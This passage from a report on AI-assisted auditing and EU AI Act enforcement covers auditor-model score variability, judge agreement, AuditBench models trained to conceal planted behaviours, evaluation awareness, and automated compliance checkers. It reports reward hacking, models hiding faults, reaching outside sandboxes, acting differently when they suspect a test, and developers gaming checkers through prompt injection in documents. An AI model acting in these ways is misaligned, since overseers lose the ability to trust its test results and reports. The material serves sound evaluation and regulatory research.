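| GPT-5.6 Sol tests DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tests Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 tests DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 tests itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across the four pairs, the codebase cut the odds of a higher score to about a quarter, and the transcripts multiplied those odds by almost 25, even though the target models were the same throughout. The codebase made little difference in the first two rows, but those scores were already close to the minimum and could hardly fall further.

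Slater and colleagues had expected the transcripts to help because an auditor could learn from them which approaches worked on that particular target. But giving the auditors only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the rise. The abstract explains how to make a coding task impossible by having the tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The original score of 1.7 therefore probably reflected the auditor's lack of ideas as much as the target's honesty. The effect also depended on how the auditors' instructions were worded. When the team used another group's instructions for testing the same behaviour, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, although a collection of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs.

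It is unclear why a codebase lowers the score. It may tie the auditor to a scenario that is poorly suited to provoking cheating, in which case 4.8 is the better guide to Grok 4.5's behavior. Agents may instead cheat less in realistic projects than in toy ones, which would make 1.3 the better guide. The judges' realism ratings rose clearly only in the two pairs where reward hacking fell. This fits the second explanation, but the evidence is weak because the other two pairs could hardly have shown a fall.

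Suppose a law barred the release of any coding agent that scored above 4 for reward hacking. Grok 4.5 would fail with a score of 4.8 if it audited itself. It would pass easily if the auditor had the codebase and fail badly if the auditor had the transcripts. It would pass with a score of 1.7 if GPT-5.6 Sol were the auditor and had no extra material. A developer testing its own model could choose the codebase and defend this as good practice, since researchers recommend realistic tests. A regulator could choose the abstract and defend that too, because safety testers should look hard for the fault.

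It seems more defensible to base legal consequences on what the transcripts contain than on an average score. If an agent falsified a test result in one session, officials can read that session and judge how far the auditor provoked it, whatever the average was. A low average shouldn't count as clearance unless several quite different set-ups produced it. The law could standardise the score by specifying one auditor model, one set of instructions and materials, and one panel of judges. That would treat developers alike, but it wouldn't make the score more meaningful, and developers could train their models to do well on a known test. The company that supplies the auditor model might also withdraw it.

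Comparing models with each other avoids only part of the problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and had no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4. When the auditor had the codebase, the order reversed, with DeepSeek at 4.1 and Grok at 5.0. The second gap could be due to chance, and neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. Even so, a regulator ranking the two models could have put either one first, depending on which audit it used.

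Twenty runs is also a small sample. When Grok 4.5 audited itself for harmful compliance, it averaged 6.5 with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 7.9, so a second batch of 20 could easily differ by a point or two. The team had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol's results for harmful compliance because a safety filter blocked the model from acting as auditor unless it had the codebase.

### Do the judges agree?

Slater and colleagues measured agreement among their three judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

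α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result if the same scores were assigned to transcripts at random. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly, 0 when their agreement is at the level of chance, and negative when it is below it. The team used a version that accounts for the order of the scores, so scores of 2 and 9 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 2 and 3.

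Agreement between the judges, measured by alpha, was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. An alpha of 0.63 means that the judges disagreed 37% as much as they would have by chance. A common convention is to require at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones, so the scores for harmful compliance fall short of even the lower standard. One judge, MiniMax M2.5, caused much of the disagreement. Its correlations with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were between 0.60 and 0.73, while those two ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order, with correlations around 0.9.

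For the realism of the scenarios, alpha was very low, at most 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most of the realism scores fell in a narrow band. Suppose two judges typically differ by half a point. If their scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, two scores picked at random differ by about 3.3 points, and a simple version of alpha is about 0.85. If all the scores are close to 8, two scores picked at random may also differ by only half a point, and alpha is then about zero, even though the judges' scores are as close as before.

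This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't make the realism scores more useful. The judges agreed that nearly all the scenarios were fairly realistic, yet their rankings of the sycophancy scenarios were almost unrelated. A regulator could not use such scores to choose the more realistic of two tests.

Changing the judge can matter more than changing anything else. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, reports that two judges gave the same verdict in 62.1% of 116 cases. For two raters and a yes-or-no question, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of models that check the work of computer-using agents, defines as:

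κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa for the two judges was only 0.163, which implies that they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. A developer that failed under one of these judges would have good reason to ask for an evaluation by the other.

Averaging the scores of several judges makes them more reliable. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of simulated people seeking help, the reliability was 0.706 for a single judge and 0.906 for the average of four. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors they all share. A critic raised the possibility of shared errors in one of Anthropic's safety reports in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, on the grounds that most of the evaluators came from the same family as the model under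 test.

Agreement with people is a better check, but Slater and colleagues did not collect any human scores. *AdaT²* (2026), a system that writes tests for conversational agents, was compared with a human expert on a sample of airline tests. Its auditor and the expert agreed on 99.4% of labels for whether the agent had passed, and on 85.0% (51 of 60 tests) for whether the test itself was valid. One expert and one subject area provide limited evidence, but the gap is plausible because checking whether an agent followed a clear rule is easier than deciding whether the situation tests that rule fairly. A regulator would have to defend both judgements.

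### Does the test find problems known to be there?

Bloom's makers checked it on models instructed to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used training to embed faults more deeply. The team trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation, into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some copies learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from fictional documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the team used two further kinds of training to teach them not to, which produced 56 models in total.

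An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Another model decided whether any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, so the agent still missed the behaviour in 42% of investigations, even with ten guesses. The tool used a second model to write many unfinished passages, had the target continue them as plain text rather than as an assistant, and passed the results to the agent. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might well do better.

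Giving the agent summaries of Petri sessions slightly lowered its success rate, to 30.9%. The summaries helped it find some behaviours. In 41 of 64 investigations, the agent with summaries recognised a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, compared with 17 without them. But it asked the target far fewer questions, and in many investigations it pursued suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations with the summaries, compared with 60 when it only chatted with the target. The test used an early version of Petri with its standard instructions, which focus on dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Petri works best with specific instructions, so these results probably understate its usefulness.

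Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the faulty models. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with most tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles models that developers make faulty by accident.

Natural faults could be harder to find than any of these planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. A researcher could also describe a planted fault in a sentence before the audit began, but a natural one may have no name yet, or may appear only when several circumstances coincide. On the other hand, the researchers had trained these models to hide their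 faults, and many real models might reveal theirs. Finding planted faults is therefore a necessary test for a tool, but only a preliminary one.

*AuditBench* also cannot show how often an agent reports a fault in a sound model (the false positive rate), because every model in it has a planted fault. An investigation that ends with ten guesses, most or all of them wrong, is acceptable for a researcher who can follow up each one. A regulator could use the guesses to decide where to look next, but not as grounds for opening proceedings.

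### Labels that follow their rule and still mislead

A tool may also apply its rule correctly and still give misleading results. Adeniji and colleagues examined this in agents that used a calculator to solve word problems. They corrupted 15% of the calculator's answers and recorded what the agents did next. Automatic detectors then labelled each transcript, for example recording that the agent had "verified" a result if it had entered the same calculation again.

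In one session, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and reached the right answer. The detector recorded no verification, which was correct under its rule, but an official who read that label would think the agent had accepted the calculator's result, when it had silently corrected it. Such silent corrections made up between 10% and 85% of the cases that the detectors could decide, depending on the model. The rule also wrongly counts an agent stuck in a loop as careful, because the agent repeats its calculations.

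A human reviewer agreed with the automatic verification label in 67 of 81 cases (83%), but a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed in 93%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29. Two other people who could not see the automatic labels agreed with each other no better than that, so the problem was partly that the concept of verification was unclear. If people cannot agree on what counts as verification, regulators need a tighter definition before they can use a detector to enforce a legal duty to verify.

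Changing a detector also changed the findings. After the first human review, the team improved the detector that tracked whether a wrong value had spread through an agent's work, and ran it again on the same transcripts. For one model, the number of undecided cases fell from 56 of 155 to 6. If a regulator updated its software, a developer's record could improve or worsen even though the model's behavior had not changed.

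Faults in the computing service can look like faults in the model. In a second set of tasks, about chemistry, one model got 52% of answers right across all sessions, but 97% in the sessions that the server had handled correctly. The same tasks cast doubt on whether results from easy tests apply to hard ones. Several models had often rechecked the calculator on simple arithmetic, but none did so on chemistry, where the numbers were too awkward to work out unaided. When a database returned a wrong value, the agents used it in 681 of 702 cases.

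### Does the model behave as it would in use?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine even a test with repeatable results and accurate judges. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Unlike a private evaluator, a regulator with a duty to monitor compliance would have to reach some conclusion anyway.

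The problem of models suspecting that they are being tested has grown since September 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, or refused to continue, in about 13% of automated audits (Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, both voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

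The same models did well on safety tests, but their good results may depend partly on their suspicion that they were being tested. In one set of more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic gave models a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 reached outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Opus 5.5 voices suspicion less often and had almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, at 3.3%. But the published rates aren't enough to determine how much of the fall is real improvement.

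*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, compares how models behave when they voice suspicion of being tested and when they don't. On hazardous tasks where the researchers could see the model's reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer sessions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the rest.

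If suspicion caused that difference, its effect on the overall result would depend on how often models were suspicious. If they were suspicious in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36%, compared with 39% without suspicion, an error that a regulator could tolerate. If they were suspicious in four-fifths, the measured rate would be 27%. The comparison doesn't establish that suspicion was the cause, though, because an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

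Suspecting a test can also make a model more likely to comply. In one *SayDo* episode, a model considered that it might be in a simulated evaluation where the right response was to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance specifically to a model's belief that its capabilities are being tested. A model that mistakes a safety test for a capability test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

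Counting what a model writes is an unreliable way to measure its awareness of being tested. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness in Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models that had set Anthropic's record. The tests differed, and *SayDo* had only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may have left out its suspicion. An outside auditor with the same limited access could easily have concluded that the problem didn't exist. Petri may also miss awareness. Most transcripts in Slater's experiments got the lowest awareness score. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Petri indicated less awareness, but other evidence indicated the opposite, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* describes Anthropic as confident that Petri was wrong. A regulator without that other evidence would have believed Petri's result.

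Developers can look for awareness of being tested in the numerical activity that produces a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives an awareness rate of about 29% by this method. Researchers can also suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. Doing so made Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with this activity suppressed, the model behaved badly less often than two earlier models did without suppression. This is useful evidence that its good behaviour was not mainly a response to being tested, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run the experiment.

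The alternative is to make the test harder to recognise. UK AISI rebuilt a real coding assistant's surroundings for this purpose, and Anthropic's researchers gave auditors a library of real codebases to browse. Both approaches made tests more realistic, but the task itself may still give the test away by being suspiciously dramatic, as UK AISI noticed. Slater's results suggest that extra realism can also come with fewer violations. The lower score is correct if realistic surroundings make an agent behave better, but if they merely hamper the auditor, the regulator will miss faults.

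### Are tests written by people any better?

Most of these faults also occur in tests that people write. The detectors that misclassified a loop as verification were hand-written rules, and the people who labelled the same transcripts disagreed with each other. Situations that people invent may also look contrived. Benchmarks written by experts contain errors too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI tool that searches benchmarks for errors. Experts had identified 24 errors in BIXBench, a set of biology tasks. The tool found 20 of them exactly and three in part.

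People also miss a great deal when they search by hand. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without AI help and 14.2% with it. But they often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change, and an official under time pressure might do the same. Small expert teams can do much better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. But each team could attempt the exercise only once, and few regulators could spare such a team for every new model.

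Hand-written tests have one clear advantage for enforcement, which is that every developer faces the same tasks and can inspect and dispute them before anyone relies on the result. An auditor model that improvises gives each model different tasks. But fixed tests become outdated, and a published one may end up in a model's training data. A regulator could combine the two approaches by having an auditor model search widely and officials pick out the situations that revealed a real fault. It could then turn those situations into a fixed test and keep it secret until use.

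### Which checks the researchers recommend

Slater and colleagues advise Petri users to pilot their study with several auditor models and see how much the choice affects the result. Such a pilot would have revealed the gap between 1.7 and 4.8 for Grok 4.5 before anyone published a figure. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing an auditing tool on faulty models trained in many different ways, since success on one kind often did not carry over to another. A regulator could include a few such models in every audit without telling the investigators which ones they are. If it also included some sound models, it could estimate the false positive rate, which cannot be estimated from *AuditBench*.

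Adeniji and colleagues want each automatic label to come with a record of the evidence for it, whether the detector's question made sense for that transcript, whether a time limit or server failure cut the session short, and any correction by a human. They keep the correction beside the original label. That would matter in a legal dispute, because the developer could see the software's original label and what an official had changed.

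*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which form of evaluation awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* also recommends reporting the different kinds separately rather than relying on one overall rate. A model that thinks "this is a test of my skills" and one that thinks "this is a test of my ethics" may err in opposite directions, which a single percentage would hide.

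Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI about what they would need before acting on an AI-assisted audit. The interviewees wanted to know which risks the audit had covered and to be able to repeat a successful attack after the developer fixed the problem. They also expected someone to maintain and evaluate the auditing agents. A regulator would need staff for that work even if the agents ran every test.

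## How AI checks documents and systems against legal requirements

The first evidence the AI Office had to examine was developers' written answers to its questions. A language model can read such documents quickly, but checking them against the law is harder than summarising them, because the checker has to know what the law requires, look for evidence of compliance, and notice when it is missing.

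### One safety report, step by step

Suppose a developer sends the European Commission a safety report on a new model, and an official wants to know whether the report satisfies Article 55 of the AI Act.

The checker first finds the provisions that apply. According to the report, training took 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, so Article 55 probably applies as well as Article 53. If the checker gets this step wrong, it will apply the wrong rules in the rest of the check.

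The AI then splits each provision into conditions that it can check one at a time. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. These requirements contain at least four conditions, and a report could meet some but not others.

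Next, the checker looks for evidence. With a long report, software often splits the text into passages and gives the language model only those closest in meaning to the condition. This search can miss relevant passages because developers use different headings for the same thing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with a model. It found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Because the search may have missed something, the checker should read the whole document before reporting that information is missing.

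Finally, the checker judges each condition and gives its reasons, with page references. For the imaginary report, the result might look like this:

| Condition | Evidence in the report | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer evaluated the model | Page 18 gives test results, but for an earlier version | Unclear: ask whether anyone tested the released version |
| The tests reflect the state of the art | Page 19 names two public benchmarks | Needs an expert |
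| The developer conducted adversarial testing | Page 22 mentions two weeks of attempts to bypass the safeguards | Stated, not verified |
| The developer documented that testing | No methods or results | Missing |

The official could then ask the developer for the missing test records, which a single verdict of "non-compliant" wouldn't have identified. The checker should distinguish "stated" from "met", since it has read only the developer's account of the testing.

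The checker could also compare the report with the EU's Code of Practice, but Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* quotes the Code's statement that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Clear conditions and open ones

A program can check whether a developer has published a summary of its training data by looking for it on the developer's website, and two officials would almost always agree on the answer. It is harder to judge whether the summary is detailed enough.

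AI can cheaply check whether a document contains certain information. *AI Transparency Atlas* used a group of language models to score the public documentation of 50 models for completeness, at a total cost of less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, turned the AI Act's documentation duties into 21 questions and applied them to 39 models. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest.

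These scores measure disclosure, so a developer that thoroughly documents a dangerous model would score higher than one that says little about a harmless model. That is the right result if the legal duty is to document the model, but the scores don't show which model is safer.

To judge whether a developer's risk assessment is adequate, a reader has to know which risks it left out, whether the tests could have found them, and how much remaining risk the law allows. Much of this information isn't in the document. A checker can ask narrower questions, such as whether the report covers cyberattacks, includes an estimate of their likelihood, and names the person who accepted the remaining risk. These questions would make reviews more consistent, but a poor assessment could contain answers to all of them.

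### Twelve compliance checkers

Companies can already use many online tools intended to check their compliance with the EU AI Act. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and selected 12 for closer study. The European Commission runs one of them, and the others come mostly from businesses, nonprofits and universities. Of the 12, eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or model documentation.

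Only the two chatbots use AI, and one mostly follows a script. The study is therefore better evidence about how people translate the law into checks than about how well language models read it. That translation still matters for AI tools, because someone has to decide which conditions the tools will check.

Tao and colleagues selected 18 articles of the Act and recorded which ones each checker covered. Coverage was good for questions about a system's category, but much poorer for the duties that follow from it.

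| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk (Article 6) | 10 |
| Classification of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | 9 |
| Duties for general-purpose models (Article 53) | 7 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 6 |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 |

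This pattern is understandable, because a company can say in one click whether it sells software for screening job applicants, but it can't show that its cybersecurity is good enough that way. These tools would therefore give a regulator little help with the duties it most needs to check.

The team also described six situations to the eight questionnaire tools and collected the 48 resulting reports. The situations were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model offered through an API, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to more than 1,000 for another. Only four of the eight tools established the user's role in their reports, although the Act gives different duties to the company that provides a system and the company that uses it.

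Much of the advice was vague. In the average report, 65% of sentences contained a hedge, such as "may" or "likely". The figure was 83% for the Commission's own checker, although Tao and colleagues rated it among the three strongest tools overall. Some hedging is correct, because the answer often depends on facts the tool doesn't have, but a more helpful report would name the missing fact and explain how it affects the answer. Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical step, though most of these did state a legal duty.

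Small changes in the wording of a question could change the legal result. One questionnaire classified a system as prohibited if the user answered yes to whether it performed real-time biometric identification. The ban concerns use by law enforcement in public places, which another tool specified in its question. A private company with a lawful system would have had to give the first tool a false answer to continue. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

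The chatbots had different problems. One chatbot, when running on GPT-4o, wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited and corrected its answer to high-risk after the user objected. A regulator couldn't rely on a tool that might change a correct answer just as easily after a mistaken objection.

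Tao and colleagues did not determine the correct legal answer for every report, so their study doesn't provide error rates. They conclude that companies should use the tools for initial orientation and not as evidence of compliance.

### How well do language models judge compliance?

Two benchmarks test language models on this work directly. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas et al., 2026) tests the early step of deciding which part of the law applies. It introduces 339 short descriptions of AI systems in four risk levels and uses them to test Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model that could search the text of the Act.

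In the results, precision is the share of the model's answers at a given level that were correct. Recall is the share of systems at that level that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Risk level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
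| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems and probably put most of the others in the "limited" group, which would give a regulator many false alarms about harmless products. It also missed about 8 of the 70 prohibited systems. These errors would be fewer but more serious. Davvetas and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of their dataset, and a stronger model might well do better.

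The reference answers are a weakness. People read the law and wrote rules for each risk level. A language model then wrote scenarios to fit an assigned level, which became the correct answer. The researchers checked some of the results but acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate them. They also concede that one scenario, in which an AI system manipulates social media to influence how people vote, could count as either high-risk or prohibited, so a model being tested could lose a point for a defensible answer.

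*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used human reference answers to test a later step, judging whether a document shows compliance. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, with each excerpt concerning one article of the Act. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

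Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and lawyers then read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real documents, and the median score was 4 out of 5. Ten language models did the same rating task with the same material, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

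The agreement scores are weighted Cohen's kappas, which count a gap of four points 16 times as much as a gap of one. The table shows five of the ten models. A positive bias means the model was more lenient than the experts.

| Model | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
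| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now more than a year old, scored 113 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the experts. At the other extreme, o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and stricter on only 1.7%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias fell but its other results got worse.

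In enforcement, a one-point error can matter more than these scores suggest. Suppose officials read only the documents rated 3 or lower. If a model gives a 4 to a document that experts would rate 3, the error is just one point, but nobody will read the document. To estimate the false negative rate, a regulator would have to choose a cut-off and then count the poor documents that the model rated above it.

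The experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, slightly below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. In the most extreme case, the risk management of a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. One of the six experts had a strong tendency to be strict and another to be lenient, and without these two alpha would have been about 0.79. Taking the median reduces the effect of such tendencies, which helps explain how a model could match the median well when individual experts didn't match each other. A close match to the median doesn't mean that the model understood the law better than the experts did.

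*AIReg-Bench* also leaves out several of the hardest parts of a real review. The model receives the relevant article and a short excerpt, so it doesn't have to find the applicable law or search a long report. The breaches may be easier to spot than real ones, since a language model wrote them into the text on request. The researchers didn't have access to real documentation because developers rarely publish it. Both benchmarks concern the Act's rules on particular uses of AI, and neither tests the duties that the AI Office enforces on developers of general-purpose models.

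A regulator could build a better test from documents its officials have already reviewed. It could remove the officials' conclusions, run the tool on the documents, and count how many breaches the tool misses and how many compliant documents it wrongly flags. The AI Office has few completed cases so far, but its staff could score the first replies independently before they look at a tool's results.

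### From legal principles to benchmark results

A checker can also start from a model's test results. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, were the first to do this for the whole AI Act. They took six ethical principles from the Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, worked out what each might require of a language model, and chose existing benchmarks to measure those requirements. They scored every result from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. *COMPL-AI* is one of the 12 tools that Tao's team later studied.

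Some of the tests closely match the legal requirements they are based on. For example, the Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so *COMPL-AI* asks a model 74 questions about whether it is human and counts how often the model says it is not.

Some tests measure something different from the legal duty. For the copyright policy that Article 53 requires, *COMPL-AI* tests whether the model reproduces passages from copyrighted books. A developer could pass this test without having a policy, or fail it despite having a careful one. For the adequate cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, *COMPL-AI* tests whether hostile prompts can trick the model. This doesn't establish whether someone could steal the model from the developer's servers, a subject of the Commission's first letters.

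The researchers left some requirements unmeasured. For human oversight, they found nothing to measure in the model itself, because oversight depends on how people use the system. They also had no adequate test for whether a model's outputs can be explained, or whether people can correct or reverse its results. They mark these as gaps, but a reader who sees only the final score wouldn't know about them.

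Average scores can also hide a model's weaknesses. Mistral-7B had the lowest score for robustness and safety among the 12 models tested, 0.40, but its overall score was 0.72. This was partly because it scored 0.99 for privacy and data governance, where every model scored at least 0.99. The privacy tests could not detect memorised personal data in any of the models, so a near-perfect score may reflect a weak test. Without that category, Mistral-7B's average would be 0.66. Under the law, a developer can't make up for poor cybersecurity by doing well in another area.

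The tested models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Guldimann and colleagues intended the tool for developers to examine their own models, and they state that it is not official auditing software. Officials could still use the mapping as a list of questions if they look at each result separately and check how closely the test matches the legal duty.

### The argument for computational compliance

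Bill Marino, a former lawyer who led the work on *AIReg-Bench*, wants to automate much more of the process. In 2024, Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology described his earlier tool, Compliance Cards. It collects structured information about an AI system and all the models and datasets in it, then uses an algorithm based on the Act's rules to predict whether the whole system complies. It was meant to cut costs for small companies that build their products from other people's components.

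Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and argue that compliance will have to become computational. Their argument has three parts:

- Manual compliance is expensive. One estimate they cite is that it could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system.
- AI systems are becoming too large and complex for any team of people to understand without software.
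- The systems also change constantly, so an assessment may be out of date by the time a person finishes it.

One proposed algorithm has two components. An "Inspector" checks whether an AI system currently complies with legal requirements. If it finds a breach, a "Mechanic" repairs the system, for example by removing faulty training data or retraining the model. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no breach.

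To work, the Inspector needs complete, current and verifiable information, even from outside suppliers. Marino and Lane accept that verifying this remotely is still an open problem. They worry most that the Inspector will pass a system that breaks the law. They call this a false positive because their tool tests for compliance, but a regulator looking for breaches would call it a false negative.

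The cost argument is strongest for small companies. A developer that spends billions on computing can afford lawyers, and it is the regulator that is short of staff. The argument about constant change is convincing for things that software can measure, such as error rates or missing logs, and it supports continuous monitoring. It is less convincing for conditions that are open to interpretation, such as whether a remaining risk is acceptable, because frequent changes to a model don't turn that judgment into a computation.

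Repeated repair also gives an inadequate document more chances to pass by mistake. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes an inadequate risk assessment 5% of the time, and the Mechanic keeps rewriting the text without improving the assessment itself. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful pass in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a Mechanic that learns from the Inspector's explanations could get a wrongful pass sooner. A developer using this system for its own compliance should therefore keep every failed version, and a regulator should use a different checker from the developer's.

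Marino and Lane acknowledge that an auditor or regulator who runs the Inspector may get less information about the system than the developer has. The Inspector's findings would then be less precise, and the developer would have to work out how to fix any problems. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an independent check.

### Clearance in advance

In *When regulations hinder entrepreneurship, we all lose out* (2025), John Nay and Troy Paredes propose that a business should be able to describe a plan to an AI agent run by the regulator and quickly learn whether the plan complies. The agent would give one of four answers, with an explanation: the plan is approved, it needs more information, it raises concerns, or a person at the regulator has to look at it. The agent could also make a first assessment of applications for licences and permits.

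The proposal covers regulated business in general, but it could apply to AI developers too. A developer might ask whether it has to repeat all its safety tests after a small update. Today it might wait weeks for an answer or guess, and the regulator might never learn that the question came up. With an agent, the developer would get an answer before the release, and officials would have a record of the question.

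The agent would need an accurate version of the law. In a lecture described by Vanderbilt Law School, Nay suggested that legal experts should encode the rules directly instead of explaining them to software engineers. This might prevent mistakes like the badly worded question about biometric identification, but it wouldn't help where the experts disagree, as Marino's lawyers often did.

Approval is the riskiest of the four answers because the agent can assess only the plan as the company describes it, and the company may leave out an awkward fact or later do something else. The company could also submit slightly different descriptions until one is approved. A regulator can detect this more easily than a private tool, because it can keep every query and notice when a company keeps asking the same thing. A cautious first version could omit approval and only ask for information, raise concerns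 or refer the case to an official.

Nay and Paredes report no trial of their proposal and do not explain who would be responsible if the agent wrongly approved something. Paredes is a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how regulators work. Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for regulatory compliance, and would presumably benefit if regulators adopted the idea.

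### Documents written for the checker

Developers have an incentive to learn what a checker scores highly. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable assessment. Tao and colleagues describe ways to do this, such as leaving out facts, choosing ambiguous descriptions and repeating a conversation until the answer improves. A document could also contain hidden instructions to the language model that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection.

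If a developer adds a missing section because an automated checker flagged its absence, and the section is accurate, the regulator has got what it wanted. The problem is when a developer improves its documents without improving its conduct. A developer could use a language model to write a convincing account of its risk management in an afternoon, with all the expected headings, without changing how anyone works.

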